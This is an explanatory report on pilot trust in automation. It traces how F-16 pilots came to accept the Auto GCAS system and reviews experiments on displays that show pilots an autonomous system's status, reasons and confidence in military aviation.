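In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors had made them uncertain. Some units flew with it off, and others turned it off for formation flying. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), the published account of that year's interviews, is more positive. It reports that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Both accounts can be true, since moderate trust may be appropriate for a new system with some faults.

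Pilots also tended to blame those faults on hardware, and unwanted activations did not damage the system's reputation as the researchers had expected. According to Lyons, pilots' reactions to an error likewise depended mainly on what they thought had caused it and what technical information they had about it. A pilot who learns that a bad sensor caused a strange pull-up has reason to distrust that sensor, but without the explanation would naturally conclude that the system pulls up at random.

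By the second year, a story was going around about a foreign student who blacked out during a practice dogfight at about 17,000 feet while training in Arizona in May 2016. The instructor, flying a separate F-16, called "recover" several times over the radio. Auto GCAS took over at 8,760 feet. The student woke, was confused for about a second, saw the ground coming up and began to pull up, but the jet had already started its recovery. Just under 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery.

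*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) notes that Aviation Week published the head-up display's video of the entire save that September. Lyons calls the save and its video the tipping point in pilots' acceptance of the system, and by the third year the save had become "kind of legendary."

Meanwhile, pilots had begun to practice the maneuver with the F-16's pilot-activated recovery function, which a disoriented pilot can use to make the aircraft right itself. In the second year, instructors were having pilots use it in training, which let them feel an automatic recovery without diving at the ground. Some later used it on operations.

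Other experiences may have mattered more to pilots' trust than the number of activations. Lyons's activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced one. If so, about two-thirds had never had the system take over outside practice by the time trust was nearly universal. Their trust must have come from other sources, such as the video, colleagues' accounts, the chevrons and the practice recoveries. Repetition did help, but most of what pilots repeated was safer than a real activation.

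The slides do not show how much each of these contributed. Saves, training and flying hours all increased together, and there was no comparison group of similar pilots who, for example, never saw the video. The number of survey responses also fell by almost half. If skeptics were more likely to drop out, trust would seem to rise even if nobody changed their mind. The responses are also self-reports, which may not match how pilots use the switch in flight.

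*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (Richardson, Truong and Choi, 2019) came closer to studying use by fitting a statistical model to survey answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Pilots' ratings of the system's usefulness were strongly related to how they reported using it, but only moderately related to their ratings of its ease of use. This fits with the importance of the saves, which are vivid evidence that the system is useful. But a single survey can't show which factor caused the other, and pilots may come to value the system because they leave it on. The field study's first-year survey also had a sample of 142, and Richardson worked on both studies, so these may be the same pilots and not independent confirmation.

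Another study, published in 2017, compared experienced F-16 pilots with novices. The researchers expected the novices to trust the system more, but the two groups reported about equal trust. The novices did show more potential for complacency, meaning a tendency to stop checking. Complacency bears more directly on safety than trust does, so a squadron commander who asked only about trust would have missed the more important difference.

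### What had to come first

The most likely sequence of causes begins with the limit on nuisance activations, which was in the design before any squadron pilot flew with the system. Without it, many pilots would probably have turned Auto GCAS off, as they had the warning systems, and there would have been no saves and no video of them to pass around. Experience, the chevrons and the familiar maneuver then made the system predictable, and the saves convinced pilots that it was worth having.

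A new kind of nuisance activation worried pilots in the second year. It had still not been fixed in the third, yet trust was very high by then. Lyons explains that pilots could understand and predict the problem, and could do something about it. Apparently, once nuisance activations are rare enough for pilots to leave a system on, they will tolerate some that they can anticipate. For systems with harder tasks than avoiding the ground, that is a more realistic requirement than having no nuisance activations.

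### Aircraft and pilots saved

The most recent count comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that on December 2, 2026, the head of the company's Israeli branch credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the Air Force's figure as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Each count has one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one jet was a two-seater.

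The system made its first save soon after fielding, when it pulled a pilot out of a steep gun attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it isn't a success rate. Still, Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot who works on the program at AFRL, considers ground collisions "essentially solved" on the F-16 versions that first received the system.

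Air forces that once hesitated now want Auto GCAS quickly. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026). Taiwan asked Washington to speed up installation after an F-16 without the system disappeared on a night flight in January 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The pilot had reported a computer failure that hid the jet's altitude and flight path, and it is unknown whether Auto GCAS would have helped.

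### Flying lower because the system is there

The designers of Auto GCAS assumed that pilots would keep flying as they had before. Three of the 15 test pilots said it would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable at lower altitude because of it. Koltai and colleagues worry that fighter pilots, who are used to turning every tool to their advantage, will treat Auto GCAS as a combat system.

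The chevrons could encourage this, since they show exactly how much room is left. Test pilots disagreed about whether they should be on by default. Pilots who test aircraft during development typically wanted them off, while those who test how aircraft will perform in service wanted them on. Ho and colleagues were also surprised to find that the chevrons might change how squadron pilots fly. By the third year of the field study, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing (attacking ground targets with the gun). Lyons lists this as a sign of growing acceptance. It may well be good practice, but it is also close to what the test pilots had warned about.

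If the system prevents 98 percent of ground collisions, pilots who use its chevrons to judge gun runs would have to get into fifty times as many near-fatal situations to cancel out the benefit, which seems unlikely. However, the 98 percent figure comes from past crashes, when nobody was using chevrons that way. Pilots who deliberately fly near the limit may meet more of the cases that the system can't handle, and they may carry the habit into a jet that lacks the system. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment in which some pilots would fly with chevrons and others without, to see who flew lower. Interviews can't settle this, because pilots may not notice that they have started flying lower.

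### From the ground to a target

Auto GCAS is defensive and requires none of the judgments about targets and purpose that weapon release does. It also has advantages that software proposing targets will lack. Its engineers could ask pilots to demonstrate the right response by flying at a hill and pulling up, then check whether the system kept the aircraft clear of the terrain. A pilot flying at a hill also knows where it is, while a pilot looking at a box labeled "probable launcher" may have no better information than the software. A limit on nuisance target proposals would therefore reflect only how many wrong ones pilots will tolerate.

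It would be hard to produce evidence as persuasive as the saves for autonomous strikes. The student's video was persuasive because viewers could see the ground rushing up and work out what would have happened without the system. Footage of a successful strike shows an explosion, and it would look much the same if the system had hit a fuel truck instead of the intended target.

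## What a status display should tell the pilot

The chevrons in an F-16 show only how soon Auto GCAS will take over, which is nearly enough for a system with one job. An uncrewed jet searching a valley does several things at once, for an hour or more, with nobody aboard. Its pilot needs to know whether the autonomy is on and working properly, which mode it is in, what it is doing and why, its level of confidence, what it will do next, and how to stop it. Leaving out each of these can lead to a different kind of mistake.

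### Seven questions

A pilot who can't see a system's health may keep relying on it after it fails. In 1995 the satellite receiver on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its antenna signal and began estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. The receiver's screen showed the change in small abbreviations, which the crew missed for more than a day, and the ship ran aground off Nantucket. A better health display shows what the system can no longer do. "Can't tell a warm engine from a cold one" is more useful than "infrared camera degraded," which leaves the pilot to work out the consequence.

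Mode confusion is believing that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951 in 2009, a faulty altimeter gave a height below ground level during the approach to Amsterdam. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, switched to the mode that idles the engines for touchdown. The aircraft slowed until it stalled, and nine people died. The cockpit display had shown the new mode, so a label alone isn't enough. The display also needs to draw attention to a mode change that the pilot didn't order. For a CCA, the most dangerous confusion would be between approval and veto, because if the pilot doesn't respond, an attack goes ahead only in veto mode.

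Designers usually show what a vehicle is doing by drawing its route on a map. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a prototype control station that draws a proposed route as a dashed line and makes it solid once the operator confirms it. Without that distinction, an operator could mistake a proposed route for one the vehicle is already following. A search display could also shade the ground the sensors have covered, so the pilot doesn't assume the jet has checked a side road it skipped.

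Pilots most need to see the software's reasons when its proposal looks wrong. Suppose it proposes sending the farther of two jets to look at a vehicle. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, larger icons mark vehicles that can arrive sooner and fainter icons mark vehicles that lack the right equipment. If the nearer jet's icon is faint, the pilot has no cause to overrule the choice. A pilot who sees only the two jets' positions on a map might reject good advice.

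Unless the display shows how likely each proposal from the software is to be right, a pilot has to treat them all alike. Some displays color each piece of information green, yellow or red to show how reliable it is. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, heavy task load reduced performance less among people whose scheduling aid used such colors than among people whose aid did not.

A pilot who can't see what the aircraft will do next may be startled by a sound maneuver and override it, or find out too late that the aircraft is short of fuel. One fuel display shows the tank as a grid of blocks, highlights the blocks a new plan would use, and marks the level at which the aircraft must refuel.

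The control for stopping a function should always be in the same place, and the display should confirm that the function has stopped. With an uncrewed jet, an abort order can leave the pilot's fighter without reaching the jet. A pilot who reads "abort sent" as "aborted" may then turn to something else while the attack continues.

### One target proposal at three levels

Chen and colleagues sort most of this information into three levels in their situation awareness-based agent transparency model, where an "agent" is software that pursues a goal. They adapted the model from the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, with one level each for perceiving, understanding and anticipating. The table applies the levels to the vehicle in the valley, using invented details.

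| Level | What it covers | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software's state, goal and proposed action | Searching the eastern road. Radar working. Proposes one missile at the boxed vehicle. |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | Length and outline match a launcher. Engine cold, so no heat match. Attack from the south avoids a missile site. |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | 60 to 75 percent likely to be a launcher. Impact 40 seconds after approval. Too little fuel afterward to search the western road. |

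A pilot who saw only the state and the proposal would know that the radar worked, but not that the label was based on shape alone. From the reasons, the pilot can see that it would help to wait for the engine to start or send the jet in for a closer picture. The forecast shows that the evidence is too weak if the pilot needs to be 90 percent sure, and that attacking now has a downside on the western road.

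In Endsley's account, understanding builds on perception, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information. They think an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. That saves reading time, but over the valley the pilot would see a doubtful 60 to 75 percent and not know how to resolve the doubt. The levels also leave out how to stop the system. Chen and colleagues cover part of that separately, saying operators should be able to change the software's assumptions and steer its planning.

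They also write that they do not expect trust to increase with transparency. A clear view of an unreliable system should lower trust in it. Much of the later research nevertheless treats higher trust ratings as a success in themselves.

### What fighter pilots ask for

During the visits to fighter bases described earlier, interviewers also asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about two systems their squadrons did not have. One was automatic air collision avoidance, which would take the controls to prevent a midair collision, as Auto GCAS does to prevent a collision with the ground. The other was an autonomous wingman, much like a CCA. The pilots read a description of each system and named the biggest barrier to trusting it.

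With air collision avoidance, fighter pilots worried most about interference. They fly close to other aircraft on purpose, to practice dogfighting or to inspect a wingman for battle damage, and they did not want the system to pull them away. Some feared that in close formation it would steer them away from one aircraft and into another. Pilots also doubted the data links, especially with aircraft that lacked the system.

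The wingman raised a wider range of concerns. The top one was extra workload in an already busy cockpit. Pilots in both groups also objected that no human would be aboard to make decisions. F-16 pilots questioned the wingman's reliability, and F-22 pilots asked whether it could adapt to unfamiliar constraints. Others mentioned hacking or the wingman flying into them.

The interviewers concluded that pilots needed to see a system's intent, function, status and limits. These four items match the seven questions fairly well, but displaying them conflicts with the pilots' main complaint, because every added line takes attention to read. The pilots' answers are also predictions about machines that none of these squadrons had flown, and the interviewers assumed there was a barrier when they asked about the biggest one.

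After the interviews, an expert showed pilots a test video in which the collision system handled a close, high-speed pass. Their trust rose almost at once. The researchers recommended using such videos but also showing failures, so that pilots don't trust the system too much.

### Confidence in the case at hand

Pilots often learn an aid's reliability as one overall figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software makes 100 target proposals, 60 in clear air and 40 through smoke. It is right about 57 of the clear-air proposals and 14 of the others, or 71 percent overall. A pilot who must be 90 percent sure before firing and knows only the overall figure should refuse all 100, losing 71 real targets. If the display shows confidence for each case, the pilot can approve the 60 clear-air proposals and order a closer look at the rest.

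*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. The researchers told 15 pilots only how reliable the network was overall and gave the other 15 continual updates on its confidence. The pilots with updates had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, which matters because ice on the tail can call for nearly the opposite recovery from ice on the wing.

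This is some of the best evidence for any display in the field, because the study measured stalls as well as opinions. It shows that confidence information helps when the confidence is roughly right, but neural networks often report more confidence than their accuracy justifies. If the software over the valley also reported 95 percent confidence for its proposals in smoke, a pilot who believed it would approve 26 wrong attacks.

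The best way to display uncertainty is less settled, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their research review. They recommend showing ranges instead of single numbers, and graphics instead of digits. In one air traffic control experiment they cite, showing uncertainty graphically helped controllers more than giving a probability, even when the logic behind the probability was included. People also misread extreme values. For example, a rise from 95 to 99 percent looks small, but it cuts wrong attacks from one in 20 to one in 100.

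They also recommend stating the chance of mission success rather than the chance of failure, because people take bigger gambles to avoid a loss. This framing seems better suited to choosing a route than to approving a target. "Ninety percent launcher" and "one chance in ten of hitting something else" express the same estimate, but only the second reminds the pilot that somebody else may be in the vehicle.

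### Cues for a dogfight

In a dogfight, the evidence for trusting the software changes by the second. *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (Halldale, 2021) describes TrustMATE, a project by the software company SoarTech in the first phase of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program. In the scenario, software flies the fighter while the pilot aboard handles other tasks and can take over at any time. SoarTech tried to show the pilot, moment by moment, how far to trust the software.

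Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a set of SoarTech slides, describes the display. It ran in a virtual reality headset that imitated a pilot's helmet display, with one color for software control and another for manual. It had three trust cues:

- A situation indicator showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and which way the fight was heading. The dogfighting software made this judgment itself.
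- A win estimate such as "W30: 75" meant a 75 percent chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. A separate assessor calculated it from how the software had done in similar situations.
- A maneuver warning showed the direction and strength of a coming turn some seconds ahead, and a voice spoke up if the turn would exceed a set G force.

It makes sense for a separate assessor to estimate the chance of winning, because software that has misjudged a fight will probably get that estimate wrong too. The assessor's estimate is still reliable only to the extent that the fight resembles earlier ones.

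In early feedback, pilots found the situation indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The win estimate was hard to compute, and Taylor thought it would probably need to combine the software's self-assessment with an outside one. The maneuver warning was not fully working during the evaluation. Taylor expected it to help more in real flight, where pilots would feel the turn.

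The pilots' request to hide the situation indicator most of the time fits experiments by Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada, who found that cues improved trust calibration and advised showing them only when trust needs correcting. Their rule compares the software's actual chance of success, the pilot's own chance, and the pilot's estimate of the software's chance. If a pilot would win 60 percent of fights and the software 50 percent, but the pilot believes the software would win 70 percent, the pilot overtrusts it and should get a cue. If the software would win 75 percent and the pilot believes it would win 90 percent, no cue appears, because the software should be flying either way. The rule works for deciding who flies, but for a weapon release, the difference between 75 and 90 percent could determine whether the pilot should fire at all.

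Taylor also found that different makers' dogfighting software did not supply equivalent data. This could be a problem for the Air Force, which wants to move software from several companies between its CCAs. A "75" from one supplier might not mean the same as a "75" from another, though both would appear in the same place on the display. Some of the software also updated its assessments several times a second, so designers had to slow the cues so that people could follow them.

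### What explanations changed

NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends where an airliner should land when it can't reach its destination. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues studied how explanations affect trust by having 12 airline pilots act as ground dispatchers. All but one had at least 10,000 flight hours. Each pilot diverted six aircraft in each of six scenarios, under time pressure.

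The planner gave its recommendations in three forms. The plain form named an airport and runway with basic facts. Another added the chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55 percent. A failed attempt meant going around or breaking off the approach. The fullest form added the reasons, sorted by phase of flight. Pilots could look up the underlying weather and charts in every form. In each scenario, three aircraft had a good option, with at least an 80 percent chance of landing the first time, and three had a best option with a 40 to 65 percent chance.

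Pilots' trust ratings were lowest for plain recommendations and highest for those that came with reasons. Pilots checked the plain ones more often, looking up weather or charts for 62 to 65 percent of them, but for only 28 to 44 percent of those with a probability attached. When an aircraft had good options, they looked at other airports in 74 percent of cases with a plain recommendation, 38 percent with a probability, and 37 percent when reasons were added. When the options were poor, they looked for something better about three-quarters of the time, whatever the planner showed them.

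Most of the change in behavior therefore came from the number. The reasons seem to have made pilots feel more trust without affecting how much they checked. Pilots may also have learned little from the reasons, because in a later interview one pilot proposed, as an improvement, essentially the decision method the planner already used.

The abstract also reports that pilots agreed with the planner more as transparency increased, but the effect was not statistically significant. Pilots agreed with 73 to 95 percent of recommendations overall, which left little room for an increase, and 12 pilots is a small sample for detecting one.

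The planner always recommended the best available airport by its own risk calculation, so pilots who stopped checking lost nothing and saved time. If the planner had sometimes been wrong, the same drop in checking would have let some of its errors through, and the researchers would still have reported the same higher trust ratings.

### Studies since 2021

The US Navy wanted software to stand in for absent crew members when it trains crews of the P-8A, its submarine-hunting patrol aircraft, and needed to know how much the software should say aloud. In *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) tested this with 45 members of the public, who commanded fishing drones in a game modeled on the P-8A task. When a drone could not drop its line, one group heard "Error," another heard "Error, Deployment," and a third heard "Error, Deployment, out of spotted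 bait."

The group with the fullest messages reported a higher workload than the group with the shortest, but was not significantly better at catching the right fish or maintaining situation awareness. Bond and colleagues suspect that long messages made players wait for a pause before giving orders. Results from groups of about 15 novices can't show how a P-8A crew would cope, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests putting reasons on a screen and keeping speech for alarms.

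In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 people with military flying experience and 14 with little or none in an F-16 simulator, where they used a tablet to direct four collaborative combat aircraft against air defenses. The tablet gave each suspected site a score from 0 to 100, and participants were supposed to treat anything above 80 as a real target. They could also check the score against each aircraft's own sensor data. This arrangement suits a busy pilot, who can read the score at a glance and look at the evidence when needed. However, participants identified targets less accurately when the scores were false.

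Air traffic controllers are a useful comparison because they too are responsible for aircraft they are not aboard. In preliminary findings, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, report that controllers said they needed to see how software made its decisions in order to trust it. But they found displays of this information helpful only to some extent. Their trust also depended on whether they could understand the displays during live work and whether the software's actions met their professional standards.

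### When a reason persuades wrongly

Experiments have found that an explanation can help a pilot catch a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several of them. In one, college students chose between plans that software proposed for a group of uncrewed vehicles. They were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when they saw all three levels of information, and they took no longer to decide. In a replication with a changed display, participants again made the best decisions at the highest level, but they took longer.

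Another pair of experiments used RoboLeader, software that suggested route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. Participants who saw a reason, such as "dense fog ahead," accepted its suggestions less complacently and chose better routes than those who saw none. When the researchers added the age of the report, as in "dense fog ahead, 1 hour," complacency and route choice returned to about the level without any reasons, but reported trust was higher. An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret because the fog may have cleared, and people may have taken the extra detail as a sign of thoroughness. In the second experiment, where participants already had information about both routes, reasons helped little and seemed to hurt people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

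Pilots in the diversion planner study received no bad recommendations, and Scielzo and Lin varied the accuracy of the scores but not the explanations. The danger that a good explanation will persuade a pilot to accept a bad target is therefore still inferred from experiments with students and simulated convoys. The inference is reasonable because the software draws its reasons from the same data as its label. If it mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher because of the truck's outline, the display will show the outline as the reason.

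A reason shown on the display should raise the pilot's confidence in a proposal only to the extent that it appears more often with right proposals than with wrong ones. Suppose a proposal has an even chance of being right. If "length matches a launcher" accompanies 95 percent of right proposals and 90 percent of wrong ones, it raises the chance only to about 51 percent. If "heat pattern matches" accompanies 80 percent of right proposals and 20 percent of wrong ones, it raises the chance to 80 percent. Both reasons would look equally convincing on the screen. Designers could work out these rates from test data, drop the reasons that barely distinguish right proposals from wrong ones, and display most prominently any evidence against the label, such as a cold engine.

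## How much to show, and who starts the handover

Reading even a well-chosen reason takes time, during which the pilot isn't looking at anything else. Handovers take attention too, because the pilot has to notice the change and adjust to it, whether the pilot starts it (a voluntary handover) or the system does (a forced one). After a test with 24 Army aviators, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) concluded that designers are right to let the pilot start handovers but wrong to show more, although the usual advice is to do both. In a literature review, the laboratory itself had called transparency crucial because it keeps pilots informed about what a system is doing and will do next.

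### The Army experiment

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop computer. They pressed a button when a warning light came on, retuned a radio when they heard their own call sign, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and held two fuel tanks near a set level with a mouse. Software could take over any of these tasks, but it performed about as well as a novice, scoring around 80 percent, so handing over everything was a poor strategy.

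The software decided when to step in using an estimate of the pilot's workload. The researchers had modeled the workload of all 192 task combinations beforehand, and the software looked up the score for the current one. When the score rose above a red line, the software chose the task whose removal would help most. When it fell below a green line, the software moved to give a task back. It did not measure the pilot, so a struggling pilot and a relaxed one doing the same tasks got the same help at the same moment.

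The experiment tested two kinds of handover, each with two displays. In the voluntary conditions, a task's switch turned red to suggest handing the task over or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot could ignore the suggestion. In the forced conditions, the software made the change, and the pilot could not start or undo one. The transparent display had an extra panel that plotted the pilot's estimated workload, showed both thresholds, and gave the pilot some control over how the software decided. The opaque display had only the switches.

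Each aviator spent ten minutes on each of the four combinations, in varying order. The researchers collected questionnaires, task scores, heart signals and eye movements, and occasionally froze the screen to ask the aviators what was happening.

Vogl and colleagues combined their measures of workload into a single score, and did the same for situation awareness and trust. They report effects as η², roughly the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside lasting differences between people. By convention, an η² of 0.14 or more is large.

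The display affected workload (η² = .35, *p* = .002), and the researchers conclude that the transparent one raised it. Situation awareness depended strongly on who started the handover (η² = .58, *p* < .001) and less on the display (η² = .29, *p* = .005). Voluntary handover improved the combined trust score (η² = .34, *p* = .002), but the transparent display did not significantly change it (η² = .11, *p* = .098). The researchers rank the transparent display with forced handover worst overall and the opaque display with voluntary handover best. They recommend the best-ranked combination as the default for operations, with explanations kept for training or available on request.

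These results are evidence against the simple claim that clear displays build trust. The panel showed pilots the software's actual rule for stepping in, which is the job of a logic display, but their trust did not measurably rise. They also did not feel they understood the system better, rating their understanding about 5.0 out of 7 with the panel and 5.1 without it.

This may be because the panel showed why the software should take over a task, but not how well it would do it. If a copilot offers to handle the radio because the pilot looks busy, the pilot learns little about the copilot's skill. The software was also equally reliable in every condition, so the experiment could not show whether the panel helped pilots trust the software more when it worked well and less when it didn't.

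### Did the panel raise workload?

The workload finding is weaker than it looks. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number on every measure meant more workload. The table restores the original sign, so higher scores mean better performance.

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
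| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Pilots' workload rating (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
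| Share of gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between the displays. Both averages were better with the panel, yet the report describes both as worse. The researchers may have mistaken reversed scores for the originals. The combined workload score can't show which display was better, because the method they used to merge the measures assigns plus and minus signs arbitrarily. Pilots' ratings of their own workload hardly differed between displays during the runs (*p* = .563) or after them (*p* = .765).

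According to the report, the opaque display also helped pilots anticipate events, but the report's averages show a large advantage for the transparent display. Pilots did understand the current situation better with the opaque display, but nearly all of that difference arose when handovers were forced.

The eye-movement data show that pilots with the panel looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often, so it probably drew some attention away from those tasks. The averages don't show that this hurt their performance. These figures support the transparent display with voluntary handover as the best combination at least as strongly as they support the opaque one.

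### Why it helped to let pilots start the handover

The case for voluntary handover is stronger. Pilots scored about 0.84 on understanding the situation when they made the switch themselves, against 0.64 when the software did. One question was which tasks had been automated during the previous round, which is easier to answer for a pilot who has just flipped the switch. Knowing this matters in a cockpit too, since a pilot who doesn't know which tasks the aircraft is doing has mode confusion. Radio scores were also higher with voluntary handover, at about 69 against 44.

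With voluntary handover, pilots were slightly worse at reporting immediate details, such as which warning lights were on, perhaps because deciding took some of their attention.

Pilots' stated trust did not differ significantly between voluntary and forced handover. Only one of the seven trust measures did after correction for multiple comparisons. Pilots looked less at the fuel task while the software was running it if they had handed it over themselves (*p* = .049). The researchers interpret less looking as more trust, but pilots may have handed over the fuel task when the tanks were stable and needed little watching. Under forced handover, they may have looked more because they weren't sure whether the task was still theirs. The software was also only about as good as a novice, so looking less could have been overtrust.

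Forced handover doesn't always damage trust. F-16 pilots came to trust Auto GCAS, which takes the controls without the pilot's approval, but they can see the takeover coming, act first or switch the system off. The Army's forced condition gave pilots no such control. The Army did not test an option between its two conditions, in which handover is forced but pilots get a warning and a quick way to take the task back.

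### How far the Army result reaches

The four tasks compete for attention, as cockpit tasks do, but the pilots had very little at stake, as in any simulator. They had no weapons to release or targets to identify, and they worked at a stationary desk.

Exposure to the software was also short. Judging by the reliance figures, it ran tasks for only about 6 to 15 percent of each ten-minute run, or roughly 35 to 90 seconds. By comparison, F-16 pilots took about three years to reach near-universal trust in Auto GCAS.

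The study tested only one transparent display, a panel about the pilot's own workload, and a different panel might have done better or worse. It also used 27 measures, so combined scores can differ even when some individual measures don't. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and short exposure, and want tests in better simulators and in real aircraft.

Experiments with students suggest the opposite effect on workload. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. A fuller display, which showed how the software had scored each vehicle, led to more accurate use of the advice, faster decisions, lower workload and higher trust.

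This display explained advice that the students then had to accept or reject, while the Army panel explained why the software was taking over a task. The difference suggests that an explanation is worth reading when it bears on a decision the operator is about to make. The students also had only one task, while the aviators had four.

### Cues that appear when needed

Constantly displayed information takes up much more of a pilot's gaze than the same information shown only when it matters. A panel that needs a half-second glance every five seconds takes up six minutes of gaze over an hour's patrol. If the information on it matters only a dozen times an hour and takes three seconds to read each time, a cue that appears only then takes up 36 seconds.

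Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention in this way. Pilots took part in live air combat maneuvers while the researchers simulated autonomous agents controlling the aircraft. The pilots also had other combat tasks, so they had to choose between watching the autonomy and doing those tasks. With the attention system on, their task performance and trust rose and their workload fell. The abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size or the number of pilots, so it is hard to say how large a benefit to expect.

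An increase in trust is an improvement only if the autonomy is reliable enough to justify it. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, a separate live-flight study by Highland, Schnell and colleagues, measured signs of trust in real time but left classifying them as appropriate trust, overtrust or undertrust to future work. The increase in trust in Smith and Schnell's experiment needs to be classified in the same way.

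*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) gives clearer evidence on how an attention cue can work. In the study, 25 students with military ties protected a simulated convoy by directing three uncrewed aircraft while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The screen showed a message, changed color or flashed only if they failed to look at an important change, such as the loss of an aircraft, within three seconds.

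Participants scored better with the cues (*p* = .013), but only those who had first done the mission without them showed a clear benefit. Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues helped everyone. If practice and cues each added 10 points, people who got the cues on their second run would improve by 20, while people who got them on their first run would score the same on both runs, because practice would make up for losing the cues. Since half the participants took each order, the average over both groups would still give a fair estimate of 10 points for the cues, provided practice helps both groups equally.

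Most participants said they hadn't noticed the cues, although a few described using the messages to decide where to send the next aircraft. The experiment supports cues as an aid to performance, but Jei and colleagues did not measure trust, so we can't tell from it whether cues make trust more accurate.

Eye tracking would bring problems into a cockpit. The researchers discarded two participants' runs with the cues because they could not calibrate the tracker properly. Jei and colleagues also note that a visual cue fails if the person is looking away from the display, as a fighter pilot often is, and they are testing adding sound. A tracker also cannot show whether a pilot understood a warning they looked at.

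Timing probably explains much of the difference between the Army result and Smith and Schnell's. A constant panel adds to what the pilot must monitor, while a good cue reduces it. The two results may also conflict less than their summaries suggest, because the Army's averages do not show that the panel made pilots perform worse. Neither study compared a constant panel with a cue carrying the same information. A fair test would give three groups of pilots the same autonomous functions. One group would have no added display, one would have a constant panel, and one would see each item from the panel only when they needed it and had missed it.

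### When pilots have to ask

Vogl and colleagues recommend giving explanations only on request. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested a similar approach with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. On each mission, students could choose between a basic display and one showing the software's calculations. They chose the fuller display on 41 percent of missions, and having the choice made their use of the advice no more accurate than always having one display or the other.

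Students asked for the fuller display more often when a mission looked hard, but hardly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. They chose it on 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The only risk was a smaller cash bonus, and pilots might behave differently when lives are at stake. Still, a proposal to attack can be wrong even when it looks easy to judge, and a pilot then has little reason to ask for the fuller display.

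Always showing the fuller display has a drawback too. When the researchers pooled their group's experiments, they found that the fuller display lowered workload and raised trust, but also made people more inclined to agree with the software. People accepted more good advice without getting significantly better at rejecting bad advice. That may be acceptable for route suggestions, but the main reason to have a person involved in weapon decisions is to reject bad advice.

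Confidence information seems to affect this second problem. In the 2024 experiment, labeling each piece of advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident gave no overall benefit. But when confidence was lower, students rejected more advice, both right and wrong, so they became more cautious without getting better at telling the two apart. That caution could be useful before a weapon release, because not striking a real launcher usually does less harm than hitting a fuel truck.

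### What to show, and when

Lt. Gen. Cropsey warned that data could overwhelm operators, which is an argument for showing them less. In the same remarks, Trevithick reports, the general cited the phone as a model because it is very complex inside but simple to use.

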